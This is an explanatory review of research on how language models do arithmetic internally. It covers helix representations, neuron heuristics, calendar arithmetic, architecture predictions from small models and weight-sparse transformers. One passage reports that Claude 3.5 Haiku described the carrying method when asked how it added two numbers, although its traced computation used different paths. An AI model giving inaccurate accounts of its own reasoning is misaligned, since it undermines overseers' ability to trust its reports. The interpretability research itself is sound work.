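The cosine and sine place the number a on a circle, where its position repeats every T steps, and the linear term a adds a straight line. Together they make a shape like a helix. The position on the circle with T = 10 gives the last digit, and the position on the one with T = 2 gives whether the number is odd or even.

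The sum 36 + 59 shows how this could work. On the circle with T = 10, 36 lies at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same as 180, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on this circle, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. Circles with smaller T separate neighbours much more clearly.

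Activation patching showed that the models use this structure. When the researchers copied GPT-J's real activation for a number into a run on a different sum, the logit of the matching answer rose by up to 8.34. An idealised helix, described by nine values, raised it by 7.21. The nine directions in which the activations varied most raised it by only 6.13, although they were not restricted to any shape.

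In GPT-J, the calculation seems to have three stages:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into logits for the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm, which adds angles. They could not find the step that multiplies the coordinates, though, so they know the inputs and outputs of the middle stage but not how the MLPs get from one to the other. Their account is also less exact than the one for modular addition, where formulas could replace most of the neurons without loss of accuracy. In GPT-J, formulas for the most important neurons gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones. The helix also described some other problems less well, such as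 division and multiplying by 1.5.

### Heuristics or an algorithm

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters add, subtract, multiply and divide. They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each follow a simple rule, rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

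One neuron in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. It is one of many neurons that contribute to the answer 158 for 226 − 68, and no single one determines it. Others respond to properties such as the first number being even.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to do the calculations. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a rule from their list. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules built up gradually during training and were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest checkpoint examined. Nikankin and colleagues saw no sign of an earlier, different mechanism,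 whereas the small network that grokked had first memorised answers.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave with a period of two, and one that responds to a range of results could be following part of a much longer wave. Nikankin and colleagues chose their categories from activation patterns, and a researcher looking for waves might have classified some of the same neurons differently. The real disagreement is about whether the neurons' rules fit together into something more systematic.

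Claude 3.5 Haiku is a third case. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how it adds 36 and 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, while the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of carrying the one, which did not match the paths they had traced. The last-digit path does the same job as a circle with T = 10, but the researchers described its features as entries in a lookup table, which is closer to a heuristic.

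### Six months after August

Questions about the calendar are a more direct test because they require modular addition. Earlier studies had found that language models represent the months as a circle. If a language model used the same algorithm as the small networks, it could find the month six months after August by moving halfway round that circle.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B instead works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It uses a similar method for weekdays and for hours on a 24-hour clock.

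They tested this by patching activations between different kinds of question. Copying the relevant part of an activation from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from the question about August into an ordinary sum made it answer 14. Copying from questions with the same month as their answer but different sums produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced 14 to 2 at this stage.

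Sometimes the patched model answered 114 instead of 14. The two numbers have the same position on all of the model's circles, which have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds digit when it answers questions about months, so the patch carries no information about it.

About 0.2% of the neurons in layer 18, 28 in total, account for most of the layer's contribution to these tasks. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, each with its own period.

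A single neuron from one of these groups can look much like a heuristic. In questions about hours, for example, one neuron responds to times that are multiples of five and to intervals that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by five. But when Feucht and colleagues summed the outputs of all the neurons with the same period, the total pointed to the correct position on that period's circle. So neurons that each follow a simple rule can together carry out a systematic calculation, at least in this layer of this model.

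The idea that networks do arithmetic with waves carried over from small networks to language models, but the complete algorithm did not. Small networks add and take the remainder in one process, using frequencies that change with the random seed. Llama instead adds first, using periods that fit the decimal system, and then converts the result. Training data are a plausible reason for the difference, since ordinary text contains many decimal numbers and a model can reuse one addition mechanism for several purposes.

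The model Feucht and colleagues studied answered 82% of questions about months correctly when the interval was at most 12. On questions with longer intervals that it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching showed that it had often calculated the right sum. It often seems to go wrong when it converts the sum into a month, such as 14 into February, and they did not work out how it does this.

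### Predictions about architecture

In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu tested whether synthetic tasks can predict which designs work best in larger models. The predictions came from networks with fewer than 100 million parameters. The test consisted of 64 runs that trained models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of real text.

Some of the models were transformers. The others were "linear" models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory that they update after every token. Allen-Zhu compared three kinds of linear model: gated linear attention (GLA), Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2. Half the models, counting transformers and linear models together, also had the layers for mixing neighbouring tokens that had helped on synthetic tasks.

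| Prediction from small networks | Result in the larger models |
|---|---|
| Mixing layers improve transformers | Held in all eight matched pairs of runs |
| Mixing layers help GLA most, Gated DeltaNet less and Mamba2 least | Held in almost every case |
| With mixing layers, GLA matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2 | Held up to 8 billion parameters |
| Linear models are worse at retrieving information from a text | Held up to 8 billion parameters |
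| Linear models learn to follow chains of facts more slowly | Could not be tested, because no model learned to do this reliably |

At 8 billion parameters, the transformer with mixing layers needed about 30% fewer training tokens to reach the ordinary transformer's final score on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. When recalling a birth year from a text with 2,000 tokens of unrelated material, both transformers were right more than 97% of the time, while the best linear model was right 68% of the time. The linear models matched or slightly outperformed the ordinary transformer on standard benchmarks, so those benchmarks would not have revealed their weakness in retrieval.

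At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, Allen-Zhu saw no clear benefit from the mixing layers in transformers. The benefit appeared only with better data and at least ten times as many tokens. When a moderately larger experiment fails to reproduce a small-model result, it may therefore just have been too noisy to detect it.

These results are encouraging for synthetic tasks, though Allen-Zhu produced both the predictions and the tests, and the results concern performance rather than mechanisms. A mixing layer gives each token direct access to the previous one, the same information that a previous-token head supplies to an induction head. The runs do not show whether large models use the layer for that purpose, or for the same purposes as the small networks did. The only prediction Allen-Zhu could not test concerns multi-step reasoning, where comparing a large model's mechanisms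 with a small one's would be most interesting.

### The argument over toy models

Neel Nanda has warned that researchers who come to the field from theory often form elegant hypotheses about toy models and never check them in the language models they care about. Nanda considers skipping this check a crucial mistake because real models are messy. Nanda does not reject small models altogether, having led the work on modular addition.

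Other researchers have argued that studying a large model on a narrow set of inputs can be more misleading than studying a small model. A large model probably has many circuits in superposition with the one under study. Most of them may stay inactive on narrow inputs, so an explanation of the circuit can look complete until someone tests it on a wider range of text. A small model trained only on those inputs has few other circuits that researchers could miss, and they can examine it on everything it was trained to do. Their explanation is therefore more likely to be true of the model they studied, and it is obvious that they still need to test whether it applies to other models.

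The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small was studied using sentences of a specific form. Such sentences make up little of the ordinary web text GPT-2 learned from, so one researcher doubted that the circuit was much more informative than one from a model trained only on those sentences.

Haiku's arithmetic gives some support to this worry. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in text without explicit sums, such as lists of journal citations, where the model could use it to work out a year from a volume number. Someone who had studied the feature only on sums would have described it correctly but too narrowly.

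The calendar questions support Nanda's warning, because the most natural guess from small networks was wrong and only experiments on Llama revealed this. But small networks also gave Kantamneni and Tegmark a hypothesis to test, the Clock algorithm. Toy models are more reliable as a source of hypotheses about large models than as a basis for predicting what researchers will find in them.

### Large models trained to be readable

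Another approach is to train models on real text but restrict them so that their circuits are easier to find. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from November 2025, are the main example. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron can read from and write to every channel of the residual stream. OpenAI's researchers trained models on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron is less able to mix unrelated features.

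The researchers then looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do a simple task. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double:

1. One neuron in the first layer detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second signal to the end of the text.
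3. The model predicts a closing mark of the same type.

The circuit still does the task when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails when they remove the circuit. Across their set of simple tasks, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. More complicated behaviour, such as keeping track of a variable's type, was harder to explain fully.

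Sparse models, in which most weights are zero, are easier to read but need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Setting more weights to zero makes circuits simpler but predictions worse. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The computation required makes it impractical to train a readable replacement for a leading production model.

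As with toy models, findings from a sparse model may not hold in an ordinary one, which might close quotation marks differently even if trained on the same code. OpenAI's researchers made a first attempt to connect the two by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing ordinary model and back. They could then change a readable feature in the sparse model and use the bridges to make the corresponding change in the ordinary one. In early tests on small models, this sometimes changed the ordinary model's behaviour as expected.
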